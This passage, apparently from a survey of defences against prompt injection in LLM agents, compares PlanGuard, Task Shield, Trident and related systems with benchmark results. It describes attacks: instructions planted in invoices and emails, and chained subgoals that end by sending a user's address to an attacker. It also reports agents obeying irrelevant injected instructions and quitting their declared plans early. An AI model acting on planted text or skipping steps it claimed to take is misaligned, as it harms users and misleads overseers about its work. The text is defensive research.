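| Proposed action | Comparison with the clean plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Email the report to the finance team | Same tool, same details | Passes |
| Download an invoice from a web portal | Tool not in the plan | Blocked |
| Email a copy of the report to an outside address | Same tool, different recipient | A model decides |
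| Email a supplier to ask for a missing invoice | Same tool, different recipient | A model decides |

The rules block a legitimate download and don't distinguish between the last two actions, so the check depends entirely on the second model. That model receives the user's instruction, the reference actions, the proposed call and the agent's stated reasoning. An agent that has read the planted invoice may state in its reasoning that the supplier requires a copy. The attacker's claim would then reach the second model even though that model never opens the invoice.

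Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard with DeepSeek-V3.2 on the 1,054 attacks in InjecAgent, and attack success fell from 72.8% to 0%. The starting rate is artificially high because they instructed the agent to execute any command it found in a tool's output. The exact-match rules reached 0% without the second model, but they raised false alarms in 27% of harmless cases in one half of the benchmark and 38% in the other. Adding the second model cut false alarms to 1.49% overall. Gong and Deng did not measure how many tasks the agent finished.

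The low false-alarm rate is weak evidence of how the check handles subgoals discovered midway through a task. According to *Trident*, no InjecAgent task can depend on what a tool returns, so a plan made from the instruction alone already contains every tool the agent needs. Gong and Deng acknowledge the gap for a request such as "Pay the bill in the email", where the isolated planner can predict a payment but not the right amount or account.

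*ActGuard* (2026) updates its reference as the task proceeds. At each step, the agent predicts which tools it might use next, and an unexpected tool triggers an audit instead of an automatic block. A portal download could then go ahead after review. But the agent bases its predictions on everything it has read so far, so planted text could make the attacker's next step look expected.

### Asking a model whether a subgoal helps

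PlanGuard asks whether an action was in the plan. A relevance check asks whether it serves the user's goal, which leaves room for subgoals that nobody foresaw. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, built an early version. A model extracts every instruction from each message, including instructions hidden in tool results, and scores from 0 to 1 how much each one contributes to each of the user's tasks. For an instruction *e* and user tasks *t₁* to *tₙ*, the total is

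C(*e*) = c(*e*, *t₁*) + … + c(*e*, *tₙ*).

The software warns the agent if the total is zero, and it blocks any tool call that scores zero. The design can handle a request such as "complete my to-do list", where the user's tasks are written in a document the agent has not opened yet.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Task Shield cut attack success from 47.69% to 2.07%. Task completion rose from 50.08% to 69.79% under attack and from 69.07% to 73.20% without an attack. Most of the injected instructions in AgentDojo are unrelated to the user's task, which is the easiest case for a relevance check. Jia and colleagues say that an attacker who adapts to the checking model may get past it.

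The request for a missing invoice should pass this check easily, since the report needs the amount. The outside copy is less certain to pass. A model might reason that sending the copy the supplier requires is a small part of handling the report and score it 0.2, which would pass with the threshold at zero.

Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, tested whether agents can make this kind of distinction. They took 89 command-line tasks and removed a necessary detail from each request. They then put the detail in a file or command output that the agent would probably come across, next to an unrelated instruction. In one task, the agent had to recover a damaged database, and one file held both a useful hint about the damage and a request to save the computer's system version.

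Most agents followed both the hints and the irrelevant instructions. GPT-5.5 used the hint in 85% of the cases where it saw one and could do the original task, but it also obeyed 73% of the irrelevant instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 used the hint in 77% of cases and obeyed only 6% of the irrelevant instructions. Agents that were good at the tasks were therefore not always selective about which instructions they followed. The irrelevant instructions were harmless, so models might refuse dangerous ones more often.

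Mavali and colleagues then added six defences against prompt injection. With GPT-5.4 mini, a filter called SIC cut the share of runs in which the agent followed the irrelevant instruction from 65% to 3%, but the share of tasks solved fell from 36% to 1% because the filter also removed the hints. Task Shield did far better with this model, where the agent followed the irrelevant instruction in 7% of runs and solved 33% of tasks, but not with the two other models tested. Task Shield uses the agent's own model as the judge, so it works only if that model can already tell a useful instruction from a useless one.

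Training may improve that judgement. *SecPO* (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to resist planted instructions and then gave it tasks that require replanning. In one, the agent had to check the rating of a pair of shoes and buy a replacement if the rating was too low. Without attacks, the trained model completed 43 of 60 tasks, the same number as the untrained model, so a model can learn to resist instructions in what it reads and still act on the facts there.

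### Giving the planner answers instead of text

Trident lets untrusted text change the plan only through short answers to fixed questions. It uses three models. The planner chooses actions and never sees untrusted text. A data model reads that text and has no tools. A policy model writes the rules for the task from the user's request, before the data model reads anything. Ordinary software checks what all three produce.

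The planner could have the data model sort each supplier's email into one of four categories: an attached invoice, a link to a portal, a promise of an invoice with nothing attached, or none of these. Anything longer, such as an address in the text, comes back sealed, so the planner can pass it to a tool but can't read it. When the category shows that an invoice is missing, the planner follows a rule prepared in advance for such emails and writes to the supplier's contact on file. The request for a copy never reaches the planner. If the planner did try to send the report to the sealed address, a rule that accepts only recipients from company records would stop it.

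An answer chosen from *k* options carries log₂ *k* bits of information, so each answer here carries two. The administrator sets a budget β for these answers and another, σ, for messages that tell the planner whether an action succeeded. *Trident* proves that, with the user's input and the models' random choices held fixed, an attacker can choose among at most

2^(β+σ)

different courses of action. The proof has been checked by computer, but the limit is loose. Eleven emails at two bits each already allow 2²², or about four million. The typical ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits for answers alone. *Trident* says that the budgets never took effect in its main tests and credits the results to the sealed text, the rules and the user's review.

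With GPT-4.1 on ReplanInject, Trident completed 54.2% of tasks under attack, compared with 20.2% for the undefended agent. Attack success fell from 68.1% to 4.1%, even when a simulated user approved every request. Without attacks, Trident completed 60.7% of tasks, compared with about 86% for the undefended agent. Runs with Trident cost $0.10 to $0.24 each across four models, compared with $0.005 to $0.045 without it.

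Progent has a model update the agent's permissions as tool results arrive, and those results can contain an attack. When the simulated user approved every update, between 7% and 41.8% of ReplanInject attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

Trident performs poorly on tasks where the text determines which actions to take and how many. On 18 such tasks, it completed only 22% to 41% of attacked runs. Trident also needs someone to think of the right questions. If "link to a portal" were not among the four answers, the planner would get no more information about the portals than an agent with a fixed plan.

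### Asking the user

Some requests are too open-ended for any checker to tell whether a subgoal is what the user asked for. If the user says "do what Jane's email says", an instruction planted in the email looks exactly like the ones the user asked the agent to follow. How often this matters depends on how requests are worded. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) cites a test of PAuth, a system that derives permissions from the task. PAuth could authorise all 100 tasks without help when the requests were fully specified, but only 71 as originally written, with the other 29 needing the user's help.

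Xiang and colleagues suggest putting a model between the agent and the user to reduce interruptions. The model would receive a structured record of the plan and the proposed change, but not the web page or email that prompted the change, and would refer only doubtful cases to the user. This would shield the model from planted wording, but the model would also have to assess a step such as "send the supplier its copy" without the invoice. The record would therefore need to show that the step came from an outside source.

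Trident prompts the user for approval when an action passes the company's fixed policy but goes beyond the rules for the task. The prompt shows the exact call and labels any untrusted content. Approval covers only that call and cannot override the fixed policy. In attacked ReplanInject runs, users received about one prompt per run.

*Trident* reports that no ReplanInject attack succeeded when a user reviewed these requests. That result assumes the user rejects every request that shows the attacker's call, and no real people took part. Only 5.7% to 8.8% of requests showed such a call, so a real user would see at least ten ordinary requests for each malicious one and might well stop reading closely. Most of the protection came before the user's review, because the planner seldom proposed the attacker's action. Even if users wrongly approved one malicious request in ten, the success rate would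 be at most 0.6%.

In the supplier report example, both emails would probably go to the user for approval. The user could approve the request for the missing invoice and refuse the outside copy, provided the labels show that the idea for the copy came from a supplier.

### Planted subgoals that resemble the task

An attacker who expects a relevance check can write a request that fits the user's task. Patlan and colleagues found that their planted steps leaked private data more often when they fitted the task better. In one of their examples, a user is looking for a recipe. The first planted step is to find nearby restaurants that serve the dish. The next is to look up the user's address to find the closest one, and the last is to send the address to the attacker's site. Each step follows from the one before, but the last has nothing to do with finding a recipe.

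A checker that compares each subgoal only with its parent could approve the whole chain. The agents that attacked Hugging Face built a similar chain without any attacker. The checker therefore has to compare each subgoal with the user's own words. Software has to supply those words, because a subagent usually has only its parent's paraphrase.

When a checker compares every subgoal directly with the root goal, deep subgoals often look unrelated until someone explains the connection. For example, "Find the euro exchange rate for 31 March" seems to have nothing to do with "prepare the March supplier report" unless the checker is told that one invoice is in euros. A checker that ignores such explanations will block useful work, but it can be misled if it accepts them, because they may rest on text from a stranger.

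Mavali and colleagues measured how an instruction's resemblance to the task affects whether agents obey it. With MiniMax-M2.7, the agent resisted 88% of instructions unrelated to the task, 68% of those that matched the surrounding files, and 50% of those tailored to the task. Placing a useful hint beside the instruction made agents 9 to 19 percentage points more likely to obey it. A sentence planted in a genuine invoice both resembles the task and sits beside useful information.

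### Plans that no software enforces

All of this assumes that the plan controls what the agent does. In many agents, the plan is only text in the model's context. It influences the next action, but no program checks the action against it. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examined 147 records of agents working on GAIA questions and software repairs, in which people had already labelled the errors. In 56 of them (38.1%), the agent finished before carrying out the steps it had declared.

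In one run, the agent planned six steps. After its first search failed, it gave "diamond" as the compound it was looking for. Steps two to six do not appear in the record.

These failures occurred in ordinary benchmark runs with no attacker involved. The study classes them as "plan hijacking" because an attacker could try to trigger the same behaviour with a false message that the work is done. The 38.1% therefore shows that agents often abandon their own plans unprompted, but it is not an attack success rate. The original labelling, which had no way to record a missing step as a security problem, gave all 147 runs a perfect security score.

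Most checks on subgoals would also miss a skipped step. PlanGuard and Task Shield can stop a tool call that shouldn't happen, but a skipped step produces no call. If the supplier agent declares the invoices complete after reading eight, sending the report to the finance team still matches the clean plan.

CaMeL's interpreter does better here because it runs the program line by line, and the model can't decide to skip a line. Rules like Trident's can also help, because they can require one action to come before another, such as reading an email before replying to it. A similar rule could hold back the supplier report until every company on the supplier list has either an amount or a recorded reason for not having one. The agent would still write that reason, though, and a reason such as "supplier sent no invoice in March" might be untrue.
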